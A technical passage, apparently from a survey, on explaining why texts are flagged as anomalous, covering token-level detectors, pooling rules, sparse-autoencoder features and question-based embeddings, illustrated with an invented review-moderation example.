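BERT's vectors depend on context, so the bank holds a separate vector for every occurrence of "handle". The vector for "handle" in a strange sentence can be far from all of them. If the shop records where each vector came from, the moderator can look up the closest match to any word and read the sentence that match came from.

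Searching the bank takes a lot of computation. With 10,000 reference reviews of 150 words each, it holds 1.5 million vectors, so scoring a 200-word review takes 300 million distance calculations. A detector that compares whole reviews needs only 10,000. Approximate search methods are much faster, but Cao and colleagues note that they may lose some accuracy.

To test the method, they needed texts with the anomalous words marked, so they made three datasets.

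| Dataset | Texts | Anomalous texts | Words marked as anomalous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 4,518 text messages | 393 | Gibberish such as "jasdhnjsdb", inserted into normal messages |
| Reviews | 1,100 Google Maps reviews of one American restaurant | 50 | Words of criticism or complaint |
| Grammar | 300 sentences | 30 | Grammatical errors |

The spam dataset tests for corrupted text rather than advertising or fraud. Half of the normal texts in each dataset are training data, and the other half are in the test set with all the anomalous texts.

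TokenCore ranked words with an average AUROC of 0.71, the highest of the seven methods tested. But its average AUPRC was only 0.036, lower than that of an isolation forest (0.047) or ECOD (0.048), a method that looks for extreme values in each dimension. At a precision of 0.036, an analyst working down the list would read about 27 normal words for every anomalous one. On the grammar dataset, the isolation forest's AUROC was 0.50, which is chance level, and its AUPRC was 0.030, only slightly below TokenCore's 0.041.

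These figures appear to come from ranking the words of all test texts together. A moderator with one flagged review has an easier task, because the odd phrase only has to outrank the other words in that review. Cao and colleagues don't report how often TokenCore ranks the odd phrase above the rest of its own text.

### Adding evidence from a word's form

TokenCore did poorly on gibberish, which a person would spot at once, with a word-level AUROC of 0.68 on the spam dataset and 0.83 on the reviews. Cao and colleagues suggest that BERT captures meaning at the expense of form, so misspellings and grammatical errors show up only weakly in its vectors. *DiFA* (Qian, Weng and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives each word two scores, one for form and one for meaning.

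The form score uses 16 numbers per word. Ten describe its characters, including its length, its share of digits and capitals, and how varied the characters are. The other six measure how well the word's vector fits those of the two words on either side. The score is the Mahalanobis distance of these 16 numbers from their average for normal words. Because each number measures a named property, calculating how much each one contributes to the distance would give a readable result, such as "too long, with too many different letters".

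The semantic score comes from an autoencoder that reconstructs a text's word vectors. A second, smaller decoder, called the student, learns to imitate the autoencoder's own decoder, the teacher. The autoencoder and the student both train on normal text only. If $\hat h_t^{T}$ and $\hat h_t^{S}$ are the teacher's and student's versions of word $t$, then

$$s_t^{\text{sem}} = D(\hat h_t^{T}, h_t) + D(\hat h_t^{S}, \hat h_t^{T}),$$

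where $D$ combines squared distance with a penalty for pointing in different directions. The second term is useful when the teacher is powerful enough to restore even an anomalous word. The student, which has learned only to copy the teacher's output on normal text, is then more likely to deviate from it.

The two scores have different scales, so DiFA converts each into a measure of rarity. If $N$ of the $R$ normal training words score at least as high as the new word, then

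$$p = \frac{1+N}{1+R}, \qquad e = -\log p .$$

With 9,999 normal words, of which 9 score at least as high, $p$ is 0.001 and $e$ is 6.9. If 99 of them do, $e$ is 4.6. The final word score is

$$s_t = \alpha_t\, e_t^{\text{sem}} + (1-\alpha_t)\, e_t^{\text{form}} + \beta_t \sqrt{e_t^{\text{sem}}\, e_t^{\text{form}}},$$

where a small network chooses $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$ for each word. The last term rewards words that look suspicious in both respects. This network needs anomalies to learn from, so Qian and colleagues made artificial ones by altering the characters of normal words, replacing their vectors, or both.

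The table gives AUROC and then AUPRC for ranking words, with BERT-base as the encoder throughout.

| Detector | Spam | Reviews | Grammar | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenCore | 0.68 / 0.014 | 0.83 / 0.053 | 0.64 / 0.041 | 0.71 / 0.036 |
| DiFA, form score only | 0.95 / 0.130 | 0.79 / 0.388 | 0.94 / 0.251 | 0.89 / 0.256 |
| DiFA, semantic score only | 0.99 / 0.260 | 0.91 / 0.248 | 0.57 / 0.034 | 0.82 / 0.181 |
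| DiFA, both | 0.99 / 0.458 | 0.89 / 0.468 | 0.87 / 0.116 | 0.92 / 0.347 |

An AUPRC of 0.347 corresponds to a list of flagged words with about two normal words for every anomalous one, which is workable. On grammar, there are closer to eight normal words for every anomalous one. Qian and colleagues reported these results for their own method, and their figures for TokenCore match the originals to four decimal places, so they probably copied them rather than rerunning TokenCore. The spam result may also overstate DiFA's performance, because the artificial anomalies used to train it include altered character strings similar to the gibberish in the test.

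On grammar, the semantic score is close to chance, and the full method, which combines it with the form score, produces a worse ranking than the form score alone. An operator couldn't detect this without labelled errors.

On reviews, the semantic score has the higher AUROC, as one would expect for words of complaint, but the form score has the higher AUPRC. This may be because Cao and colleagues counted a positive review as normal only if it had no grammatical errors, so careless writing may help to identify the negative reviews. DiFA highlighted the misspelled word "Tastless", for example.

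### Splitting the vector into blocks

Yan, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *SIM*, also blame how TokenCore measures distance. They argue that a subtle anomaly affects only a few dimensions, and the many normal ones hide it. Suppose a normal word differs from its nearest match by 1 in each of 768 dimensions, for a squared distance of 768. If gibberish doubles the squared differences in 64 of those dimensions, the total rises by only 8 per cent.

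SIM therefore cuts each word vector into blocks of consecutive dimensions, $z^{(1)}, \dots, z^{(m)}$. It then applies attention between the blocks of one vector, in the same way that a transformer applies it between tokens:

$$\tilde z^{(i)} = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_{ij}\, V z^{(j)}$$

The weights $a_{ij}$ depend on the blocks, so an unusual combination of blocks can affect the result even if each block looks normal on its own. A small network turns the updated blocks into a score.

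SIM also trains on artificial anomalies. To make one, it pushes a normal word's vector away from its nearest neighbours, then moves it back to its original distance from the centre of the data. The resulting vector lies close to normal vectors but doesn't correspond to any real word. Training pulls the scores of normal words towards 0 and pushes those of the artificial anomalies above a fixed margin.

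Yan and colleagues used the same three datasets and ran every method three times. SIM averaged an AUROC of 0.82 and an AUPRC of 0.173 for words, compared with 0.72 and 0.034 for TokenCore. On reviews, TokenCore had the higher AUROC, 0.82 to SIM's 0.75, but SIM's AUPRC was over three times as high. Yan and colleagues also asked GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model from 2025, to find the anomalous words. It had a higher AUPRC than SIM on spam, 0.388 to 0.287, but did worse on the other two datasets. SIM's averages are below DiFA's, but the two teams, which share three members, did not compare their methods directly.

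When Yan and colleagues replaced the attention between blocks with an ordinary network, SIM's AUROC on spam fell from 0.98 to 0.49. Replacing the artificial anomalies with random noise had the same effect. TokenCore, which doesn't train a detector, scored 0.70 in the same experiments. These results suggest that SIM's training is fragile, and a team with no labelled anomalies might not notice that it had failed.

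The results on gibberish also cast doubt on the claim that BERT smooths it away. SIM and DiFA's semantic score both reach about 0.98 using only BERT's vectors, so those vectors must contain the information needed to detect gibberish, and TokenCore's distance fails to use it. ECOD and the isolation forest, which examine dimensions individually, reached 0.82 on the same data, which fits the claim that gibberish shows up in particular dimensions. The smoothing explanation is better supported for grammatical errors. Yan and colleagues show that BERT gives "am" and "is" very similar vectors, and on grammar SIM (0.72) and DiFA's semantic score (0.57) are well below the form score (0.94). That comparison uses only 30 incorrect sentences.

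SIM's ranking is better than TokenCore's, but its scores are harder to explain. With TokenCore, the moderator can read the normal sentence that provides the closest match. SIM identifies a suspicious word, but a second trained network produces the score, so explaining why the word scored high requires explaining that network.

### Combining word scores into a text score

The shop still needs a single number for each review to decide whether to flag it, and different rules for combining word scores can lead it to flag different reviews. In this invented example, each review has 200 words and an ordinary word scores 1. For simplicity, the six tokens of the tribunal phrase count as six words.

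| Review | Average | Maximum | Average of the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle review, with six words scoring 5 | 1.12 | 5 | 5 |
| Toaster review, with one rare brand name scoring 6 | 1.03 | 6 | 2 |
| Review in an unusual style, with every word scoring 1.3 | 1.30 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Each rule ranks a different review first. Averaging the scores dilutes the tribunal phrase, just as averaging token vectors does, while taking the maximum gives too much weight to a harmless brand name.

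TokenCore averages the token scores. Yan and colleagues chose the maximum for SIM because anomalous words often make up less than 1 per cent of the total. DiFA computes four candidate scores, including the maximum and the average of the highest scores, and uses a small network to weight them for each text. Qian and colleagues compared several rules for combining the same word scores from DiFA. The table shows the results for detecting anomalous texts, averaged over the three datasets.

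| Rule | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.830 | 0.377 |
| Maximum | 0.857 | 0.554 |
| Average of the highest scores | 0.871 | 0.542 |
| DiFA's weighted combination | 0.872 | 0.597 |

DiFA's weighted combination improves AUPRC but barely changes AUROC compared with averaging the highest scores. Averaging the highest scores makes it obvious which words count towards the text's score. On grammar, even the plain average had a higher AUROC than DiFA's combination, 0.76 to 0.73.

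### Learning how to pool

*AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) keeps one score per text but replaces the average of the token vectors with a learned weighting. The paper illustrates the problem with averaging using two-token texts whose token vectors have two dimensions. Normal texts have one token near $(1, 1)$ and one near $(-1, -1)$, while anomalous texts have one near $(1, -1)$ and one near $(-1, 1)$. Both kinds average to about $(0, 0)$, so a detector that uses only the average cannot separate them.

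AP-OOD learns $M$ query vectors $w_1, \dots, w_M$ from normal texts. Each query gives more weight to the tokens that match it:

$$a_{jt} = \frac{\exp(\beta\, w_j^{\top} h_t)}{\sum_{u=1}^{T} \exp(\beta\, w_j^{\top} h_u)}, \qquad d^2 = \sum_{j=1}^{M}\Bigl(\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_{jt}\, w_j^{\top} h_t - c_j\Bigr)^2$$

Here $c_j$ is the same weighted sum computed over all tokens in the reference set, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the weights favour matching tokens. With $\beta = 0$, every token gets the weight $1/T$. If there are also as many queries as dimensions and all texts are equally long, $d$ is the Mahalanobis distance of the ordinary averaged embedding.

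In the two-token example with query $(1, 1)$ and $\beta = 1$, the tokens of a normal text have dot products of 2 and $-2$ with the query, so their weights are 0.982 and 0.018 and the weighted sum is 1.93. In an anomalous text, both dot products are 0, so the weighted sum is also 0. The squared distance is therefore about 0 for normal texts and 3.7 for anomalous ones.

Hofmann and colleagues tested this on PEGASUS, a summarization model trained on BBC articles, by detecting texts from four other sources, including news sites, Reddit posts and chat dialogues. AP-OOD averaged an AUROC of 0.989, compared with 0.884 for Mahalanobis distance on averaged vectors. AP-OOD was trained only on normal texts, but the researchers chose its settings using general web text as sample outliers. In a separate comparison that varied only $\beta$, the AUROC rose from 0.841 at $\beta = 0$ to 0.990 at $\beta =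 0.25$, so most of the gain seems to come from the weighting. The benefit was smaller for a translation model, where AP-OOD scored 0.748 and the best method using averaged vectors scored 0.710.

The better detection did not show which words were unusual. The researchers plotted the attention weights for four generated summaries, one for each unfamiliar source, and found it hard to trace the anomaly to one token or a few. This may be because an article from another news site can differ from a BBC article in many small points of style, none of them unusual on its own.

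### Anomalies without an anomalous word

Cao and colleagues list several anomalies that belong to a whole text, including missing parts of sentences, disordered words, contradictions, inconsistent topics and sudden changes of style. They define a text as anomalous if it contains an anomalous word or has an unusual overall representation, but TokenCore measures only the word distances.

A missing word has no vector to score. "The lid off after a week" lacks a verb, so any high score has to fall on a neighbouring word such as "off", even though that word is correct. Even when no word is missing, an error may not belong to a single word. In "a social issues", DiFA gives its highest score to "issues", but removing "a" would also fix the phrase.

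TokenCore can also miss a text that combines topics normally found apart. Suppose every word about kettles has the vector $(1, 0)$, every word about toasters has $(-1, 0)$, and each normal review is about only one of the two. If a review switches from a kettle to a toaster halfway through, every word has an exact match in the memory bank, so TokenCore's score is 0. The review's average embedding is $(0, 0)$, at a distance of 1 from every normal review's average, so a detector that uses averaged embeddings would find it easily.

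Each token's vector depends partly on the surrounding words, so "toast" may have an unusual vector in a review that began with kettles, and TokenCore might catch the change of topic. But this also makes the highlighting less reliable. In the kettle review, "limescale" could score high because of the tribunal phrase beside it, and the moderator would see an ordinary word marked as anomalous.

Some anomalies may not show up in the token vectors at all. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *How is BERT surprised?*, fitted Gaussian distributions to token vectors at the intermediate layers of three language models. In RoBERTa, which performed best, errors of grammar and word form raised the anomaly score in earlier layers than errors of meaning did, so the layer where the score rises is a clue to the type of anomaly. Violations of common sense did not raise the score at any intermediate layer. In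 the lower layers, the score mostly reflected how rare a word was, so a detector that used those layers would tend to highlight brand names.

A shop could run a token scorer alongside its embedding detector and compare their results. If a review's embedding is far from normal but none of its words score high, the moderator should look at the review's topic, order, style or length before searching for an odd phrase.

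## Re-expressing the embedding in named features

A text can be unusual in topic, style or structure without containing an odd word, and no single dimension of its embedding stands for any of these properties. A named feature, which is a direction in the embedding space or a question about the text, can stand for such a property and has a description a person can read. If the kettle review's flag came with the note "mentions legal proceedings, gives no verdict on the product", the moderator would know what to look for.

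### The sparse autoencoder

An ordinary autoencoder compresses an embedding into a narrow middle layer. In a sparse autoencoder, the middle layer is wider than the embedding, with $M > d$ numbers, but only a few of them can be nonzero for any one text. As Peng, Movva and colleagues explain in *Position* (2026), this design relies on each text containing few concepts, the same property that makes superposition workable.

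The first half of the network turns an embedding $x$ into feature values $f$, and the second half rebuilds the embedding from them:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i\, w_i$$

Each feature $i$ has a direction $w_i$, a column of the second half's weight matrix. The full set of directions is called the dictionary. Training adjusts all the weights to make $\hat x$ close to $x$. There are two common ways to keep $f$ sparse.

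One is to add a penalty on the size of the feature values, known as an L1 penalty:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat x \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{M} |f_i|$$

The directions need a fixed length, usually 1, because training could otherwise shrink the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving every value and doubling the length of every direction. The penalty also shrinks the values themselves. If a single feature with true value $v$ is present, the loss is $(v - f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is smallest at $f = v - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, a true value of 1 becomes 0.9, and anything below 0.1 becomes 0.

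The other way is to keep the $k$ largest values, set the rest to zero, and train on the reconstruction error alone. This top-$k$ rule avoids the shrinkage but allows every text the same number of features, whether it is a one-line complaint or a long comparison of five kettles.

Even the right features may not rebuild the whole embedding. In the earlier example of three colours in two dimensions, an embedding with red and green gave each of those two colours only half its true value. A sparse autoencoder that used the three colour directions in both its encoder and decoder would therefore rebuild half of that embedding and leave the other half in the remainder, $\varepsilon = x - \hat x$.

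A clear advantage of features over dimensions is that the moderator's list of features doesn't depend on the arbitrary choice of axes, provided the dictionary rotates with the embeddings. If someone rotates every embedding by $Q$, replacing $W_{\text{enc}}$ with $W_{\text{enc}}Q^{\top}$ leaves the feature values unchanged, since $W_{\text{enc}}Q^{\top}Qx = W_{\text{enc}}x$.

### Giving the features names

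Training produces a direction for each feature but doesn't describe what the feature represents. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) give a language model ten phrases in which a feature is active and ten in which it isn't, and ask what the first ten have in common. The answer, such as "mentions of dogs", becomes the feature's label.

A label is a guess, so some researchers test it. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) give a language model only the label and 50 documents and ask it to predict how strongly the feature is active in each. They score the label by the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings, and discard features whose labels score below a threshold such as 0.7.

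Researchers can also check whether a feature has a recognizable meaning without writing a label for it. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) looked at sets of five short passages, four of which activated the same feature, and tried to pick out the fifth. They were right 65 per cent of the time across 56 features, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. A third of the features scored above 80 per cent and one in seven below 30. Accuracy was higher, at 78 per cent, when the feature was strongly active. These features came from a small language model with 135 million parameters, so the exact rates may not hold for larger models.

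### From a flag to a list of features

If the shop trains a sparse autoencoder on its own embeddings, it can divide the detector's distance among the features. Write the new review $x$ and its third-nearest neighbour $r$ as sums of features plus remainders, subtract one from the other, and take the dot product with $x - r$:

$$\lVert x - r \rVert^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \bigl(f_i(x) - f_i(r)\bigr)\, w_i^{\top}(x - r) \;+\; \bigl(\varepsilon(x) - \varepsilon(r)\bigr)^{\top}(x - r)$$

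The offset $b_{\text{dec}}$ cancels. A feature contributes if its value differs between the two reviews and its direction points along the difference between their embeddings. When two features' directions overlap, each feature gets half of their shared contribution, as with the Shapley value. In this invented example, the squared distance for the kettle review is 0.22.

| Feature | Kettle review | Neighbour | Contribution |
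|---|---|---|---|
| Courts and legal hearings | on | off | 0.08 |
| Recommendation to buy or avoid | off | on | 0.03 |
| Days of the week | on | off | 0.02 |
| All other features | | | 0.03 |
| Remainder | | | 0.06 |

The second row is something that highlighted words can't show, because a missing recommendation has no word to highlight.

A shop whose autoencoder was built for a different model from the detector's can still compare the review with the reference set. It counts how many of the 10,000 reference reviews activate each feature, then lists the features that are on in this review but usually off, or the reverse. If 2 reference reviews activate the legal feature and 9,100 activate the recommendation feature, both go on the kettle review's list, because that review activates the first but not the second. But the list describes how the other model represents the text. The detector's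 embedding may not contain the same information, so a feature near the top of the list may have had no effect on the score.

Rare features also occur in normal texts. If 60,000 features each occur in one review out of 10,000, a normal review contains six of them on average, so a single rare feature is weak evidence of an anomaly. A list that treats features one at a time would also miss a review that mentions both bleach and vinegar, since each is fairly common. If 5 per cent of the 10,000 reviews mention bleach and 8 per cent mention vinegar, about 40 should mention both by chance. If only one does, the combination is anomalous, and finding it requires counting pairs of features.

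### Tests on text

Jiang and colleagues built a toolkit for describing collections of text in this way. Each text goes through a "reader" model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, and a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features converts the vector of every token. The value of a feature for the whole text is its largest value over the tokens:

$$v_i = \max_{t}\, f_i(h_t)$$

Unlike averaging, this doesn't dilute a short phrase, so the six tokens about the tribunal would turn on the legal feature just as strongly in a 200-token review as in a 20-token one. But longer texts turn on more features. A feature that fires at random on one token in a thousand appears in 2 per cent of 20-token texts and 18 per cent of 200-token ones, so a review can look odd just because it is long.

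The toolkit finds how two collections differ by comparing how often each feature occurs in them. For film descriptions with known genres, a language model rated how well the top five features matched the true difference, and the average score was 0.75 out of 1. For answers that a model had written in different tones, the average was 0.8. Asking a language model to find the differences directly used 2 to 8 times as many tokens and, on real data, found smaller differences.

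In a test closer to anomaly detection, Jiang and colleagues hid ten artificial texts with odd combinations, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. They searched for pairs of features that had unrelated labels but occurred together far more often than chance. The search recovered the planted combinations, whereas a language model given the same texts in ten shuffled orders found them in only some of those orders.

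The features can also capture form where ordinary embeddings capture topic. For the query "model stuck in repetitive loop", an ordinary embedding model returned a text that discussed such a problem, while a search using the features returned one that repeated itself. In the training data of the language model Tulu 3, the toolkit linked mathematical prompts to answers that contained "hope". The researchers traced the link to the phrase "I hope it is correct", which led them to hypothesize that the model had learned to add it. They then tested the model on new prompts and confirmed that it added the phrase when answering problems with several parts and a named character.

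None of these tasks involves explaining why one particular text is unusual, but as in anomaly detection, the analyst doesn't know in advance what to look for. Peng and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders are useful in such cases. When the concept is known, simpler methods usually do at least as well. Peng and colleagues cite a comparison on 113 classification tasks in which classifiers built on the features did not beat classifiers built on the original vectors, and point out that a reconstruction holds less information than the vector it approximates. The shop could therefore use the features to suggest a cause, such as the kettle review's mention of legal proceedings, then test it by deleting the phrase and rescoring the review.

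Dugan and colleagues built a detector of AI-written text that uses named features directly. It is a supervised classifier trained on labelled human and AI texts. They took vectors from four layers of Gemma 2, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, extracted features, kept each feature's largest value over the text, and dropped features whose labels scored poorly. The classifier decides using a weighted sum of the remaining features, so each feature contributes its value times its weight.

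The table gives AUROC in per cent. The first column of results uses held-out texts from the training collection, and the other two use texts from different sources.

| Classifier | Same collection | COLING test set | RAID test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, fine-tuned as a detector | 99.8 | 85.6 | 93.6 |
| Counts of about 930 linguistic features | 81.9 | 77.7 | 77.5 |
| Named features of the fine-tuned detector | 99.2 | 82.4 | 92.0 |
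| Named features of the original Gemma 2 | 96.9 | 95.3 | 94.5 |

The scores in the last row are three points lower on familiar text and almost ten points higher on one of the unfamiliar sets. The scores in the third row follow those of the detector it came from, including the drop on unfamiliar text. An explanation of a particular detector should match its behavior in this way, but this also means that readable features don't repair a detector that relies on the wrong things.

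The features did expose a likely flaw in a benchmark. All the trained classifiers detected AI-written peer reviews almost perfectly. One of the strongest features for GPT-4o's reviews was a double colon after a bold heading, which appeared in 54,293 of its reviews and 11 human ones. Dugan and colleagues suspect that such quirks make the task artificially easy, but add that a consistent formatting habit may be a legitimate clue.

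They also tested the labels by giving a language model one feature's label, having it remove that property from a document, and measuring how much the classifier's output changed. Across features, the correlation between the predicted and actual change was 0.69 to 0.81 on peer reviews but only 0.36 to 0.62 on general text. The rewrites also shifted other features somewhat, so part of each change may have come from those. When a model rewrote AI-written documents without guidance, at most 8.7 per cent passed as human, compared with 60 to 100 per cent after three rounds guided by the feature list. The list evidently covers much of what the classifier relies on, and a fraudster with access to it could use it to avoid detection.

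### Detecting anomalies with features in images

Two recent studies apply sparse autoencoders to anomaly detection itself, both with images. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, introduced SAID, which detects pictures unlike those an image classifier was trained on. It computes top-$k$ feature values $f$ at several layers of the classifier and compares them with the average values $\mu$ for the class that the classifier predicts:

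$$s = \frac{f^{\top}\mu}{\lVert f \rVert\, \lVert \mu \rVert}$$

The final score is the average over layers, and a low score means an anomaly. Both unexpected and missing features lower it. If the class average is $(1, 1, 1, 0)$ and an image has $(1, 1, 0, 1)$, the similarity is 0.67. Switching off only the unexpected fourth feature raises it to 0.82, and switching on only the missing third feature raises it to 0.87.

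On images from outside the classifier's training classes, SAID averaged an AUROC of 92.4 per cent with a vision transformer. The best of seven established methods, which uses Mahalanobis distance, reached 89.4. With ResNet-50, an older type of image network, the gap was smaller, at 89.6 to 89.3. A score built on features can thus match or beat ordinary scores, at least for images, and it needs no separate attribution step.

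For the vision transformer, SAID keeps 128 of 2,048 features active at the earlier layers and 384 at the later ones. That is far more than anyone would read, yet accuracy kept improving up to about 448 active features. Karmacharya and colleagues labelled the features and had a vision-language model judge whether the most active ones fitted each image. The features fitted normal images more often than anomalous ones. A poor fit is therefore a sign that something is wrong with the image, but it also means that the labels are less reliable on anomalous images, which are the ones that need explaining.

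### Editing a feature and scoring again

De Santis, Leo and Brambilla (2026), in *Augmenting Visual Anomaly Detection with Automated Interpretability*, started from PatchCore, which uses the same nearest-neighbour rule as TokenCore but applies it to small patches of product photographs instead of words. The researchers trained the sparse autoencoder on the difference between each patch vector $z$ and its nearest normal match $m$, so that the features describe deviations from normality:

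$$z - m = \sum_{j} f_j\, w_j + \varepsilon$$

Each type of product got its own dictionary of 64 features, with at most four active per patch. A multimodal language model saw patches where a feature was strongly active, along with similar patches where it was off. It described the feature and labelled it as an anomaly, a distractor (such as glare or ordinary variation), or uncertain. The researchers then changed the feature values and rebuilt the patch:

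$$\tilde z = m + \sum_j c_j\, f_j\, w_j + \varepsilon$$

The factor $c_j$ is 0 for distractors, 1 for uncertain features, and a number from 1 to 5 for anomalies. The unmodified PatchCore then searches for the nearest normal patch again and computes a new score. Suppose glare moves one patch 0.3 away from normal and a faint crack moves another 0.25 away, so PatchCore ranks the glare higher before the edit. If the edited patches have no closer normal match, removing the glare feature lowers the first distance to 0, and doubling the crack feature raises the second to 0.5.

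The table shows AUROC in per cent for 40 types of product, and for three more types photographed under changed lighting, position or background. Every edit in the table suppresses some features and amplifies others.

| Basis for choosing which features to edit | 40 product types | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 87.24 | 60.69 |
| Random choice | 85.45 | 60.62 |
| How well each feature separates the calibration images | 88.11 | 56.38 |
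| The language model's labels | 88.57 | 65.99 |

The labels help slightly on the 40 product types and more under changed conditions, where the rule based on calibration images made results worse. Both rules used the same images and features, so the labels seem to add information about which differences matter. De Santis and colleagues warn that the edits made results worse for some product types.

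The edits are stronger evidence than the labels because changing a feature while holding everything else fixed shows directly how much the score depends on it. A label only summarizes the patches on which a feature was active. A feature labelled "crack" could accompany cracks and still contribute nothing to the score, for instance because it points at right angles to the deviation that PatchCore measures. In one photograph, suppressing a feature described as an upside-down packet label lowered the anomaly score by about 42 per cent. In a photograph of a normal can, suppressing a glare feature lowered the score by 29 per cent.

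The researchers repeated this for each feature separately. Suppressing features labelled as anomalies lowered the scores of anomalous images more than those of normal ones, and amplifying them had the opposite effect. Features labelled as distractors affected both kinds of image about equally. This supports the labels on average, but an edit tests only how a direction affects the score, not whether its label is accurate. Suppressing feature 17 might show that it raises the score, for example, even if "upside-down label" is the wrong description of it.

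The shop could do the same with the difference between a review and its third-nearest neighbour. It would need some known anomalies, since half of De Santis and colleagues' calibration images were defective. An edited vector also may not be the embedding of any possible review.

### What a dictionary can miss

A dictionary trained only on normal reviews may have no feature for what makes a new review unusual. Suppose legal language has its own direction $u$ of length 1, and the closest feature in the dictionary is "formal complaint", with a dot product of 0.6. The autoencoder gives "formal complaint" a value of 0.6 and leaves a remainder of length 0.8, which accounts for 64 per cent of the squared length. The moderator would see "formal complaint" at the top of the list and not know that the list left out most of the anomaly.

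The shop should therefore show the remainder's share next to the features. A large remainder means that the text is unusual in a way the dictionary can't express. De Santis and colleagues put the remainder back after every edit because it may hold signs of anomalies that were absent from their calibration images. Training the dictionary on a broader collection helps, but gaps remain. Jiang and colleagues found labels for only 61,521 of the 65,536 features they used, and they suggest that the supplier had removed many features for harmful content, which are probably the ones content moderators need most.

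Features can also divide a topic in ways that make an anomaly harder to explain. A larger dictionary may split "courts and legal hearings" into "tribunals", "adjournments" and "contracts". Its contribution of 0.08 in the kettle example might then become 0.03, 0.03 and 0.02, and no single legal feature would stand out above the missing recommendation.

Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose the embeddings of kettle reviews contain two perpendicular unit vectors, "kitchen appliance" and "kettle". Representing them separately takes two features with a value of 1 each, for an L1 penalty of $2\lambda$. A single feature that points halfway between them can represent the same vector with a value of 1.41, for a penalty of $1.41\lambda$. Sparse training therefore favours a "kettle" feature that also carries the appliance meaning, and the "kitchen appliance" feature stays off for kettles but still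 turns on for toasters and blenders. If the reference set is mostly reviews of other appliances, the list for an ordinary kettle review will include "kitchen appliance" as unexpectedly off.

Feature labels can be wrong. Dugan and colleagues had language models turn the labels of some features into search patterns, then compared the matches with the places where the features were active. About half the labels were almost exactly right, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees. Dugan and colleagues describe a feature that responds to "Tom" only after "Hello". If the name always follows the greeting in the data, the feature will be labelled "the name Tom", and the label will pass every test on that data. This matters more for anomalies than for ordinary texts, because an anomaly may well contain "Tom" without "Hello", and the feature would then be inactive even though its label implies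 that it should respond. Jiang and colleagues relabelled their top 200 features before reporting differences between models. Relabelling with text similar to the data also improved their search results.

Finally, because training starts from random weights and many dictionaries reconstruct the embeddings about equally well, a second training run can split or merge features differently and give the moderator a different list for the same review. The dictionary's size must also be chosen. *SPG* (Nanaumi, Tsuzuki and colleagues, 2026) built reference vectors for normal and defective image patches, each from a few dictionary features. It tested dictionaries of 2,048 to 8,192 features, and the best size depended on the dataset and the measure of accuracy. A feature that appears across several runs and sizes is a safer basis for an explanation than one that appears once.

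### Embeddings made of answers to questions

A team that can replace its encoder can choose an embedding with readable dimensions. *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions* (2024) introduced QA-Emb, which prompts a language model with a fixed list of yes/no questions about a text and records each answer as 1 or 0. In an example from *A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings* (2024), the text "Apple is a technology company" gets the answers yes, no and no to questions about AI, sports and food, so its embedding is $(1, 0, 0)$.

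The squared distance between two texts is then the number of questions on which they differ, because two answers to a question differ by either 0 or 1. If the kettle review differs from its third-nearest neighbour on 30 questions, its anomaly score is $\sqrt{30}$, and those 30 questions explain it completely. The moderator can easily check them by reading the review and answering them.

Good questions are hard to find and take a lot of computation to answer. The 2024 framework groups a large collection of texts into clusters and has a language model write questions whose answer is yes for one cluster and no for the others. *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions* (Oda, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to 5,000 clusters and got 16,419 questions. Answering each question separately for each of 10,000 reference reviews would take 164 million calls to a language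 model.

The framework therefore trains a small model to predict the answers from an ordinary embedding. In Oda and colleagues' version, each question gets its own predictor, which learns from a language model's answers for 100 texts. This brings back some of the original problem, because the predictor can't recover a phrase that pooling has averaged away and may predict the wrong answer for a text unlike its 100 examples. The 30 differing answers would still account for the whole score, but some of them could be false.

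Oda and colleagues also tried to shorten the list. They split the clusters repeatedly to get questions at four levels of detail, with 861 at the second, 3,462 at the third and 13,914 at the fourth. The fourth level performed about as well as the original framework on similarity, clustering and search. The third was only slightly worse and had far fewer questions, so they consider it the best compromise. They also linked each detailed question to a general one that follows from it, so a reader can see "Is it about health?" instead of several narrower questions.

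This shortcut works better for similarities than for anomalies. If two texts get a yes to a narrow question, both should also get a yes to the general one. But an anomaly consists of answers that differ, and a no to "Does the text mention a tribunal?" doesn't imply a no to "Is the text about legal matters?" A neighbouring review that mentions consumer rights could get a yes to the general question, which would hide the difference.

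Opitz and colleagues judge that question-based embeddings don't yet seem to be quite as accurate as ordinary ones, probably because it is hard to find questions that work for every kind of text. They add that the published comparisons mostly used weak baselines or a single domain. Oda and colleagues, however, describe the 2024 framework's results as comparable to those of ordinary embeddings. An operator would have to test the accuracy on its own anomalies, because the score can't reflect anything the questions don't cover.

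### Sub-embeddings for chosen aspects

S3BERT, from *SBERT studies Meaning Representations* (Opitz and Frank, 2022), keeps ordinary numbers in its embedding but reserves groups of them for particular aspects of meaning. Fifteen aspects, including negation, quantity, named entities and who did what to whom, get 16 of the 384 dimensions each, and the other 144 hold everything else.

To train it, the researchers converted sentences into graphs that make their meaning explicit and measured how similar the graphs were in each aspect. If $M_k$ is the graph similarity of two sentences in aspect $k$, and $F_k$ and $F_k'$ are their sub-embeddings, training minimizes

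$$\frac{1}{15}\sum_{k=1}^{15}\bigl(M_k - \beta_k \cos(F_k, F_k')\bigr)^2 + \bigl(\cos(e_0, e_0') - \cos(e, e')\bigr)^2 ,$$

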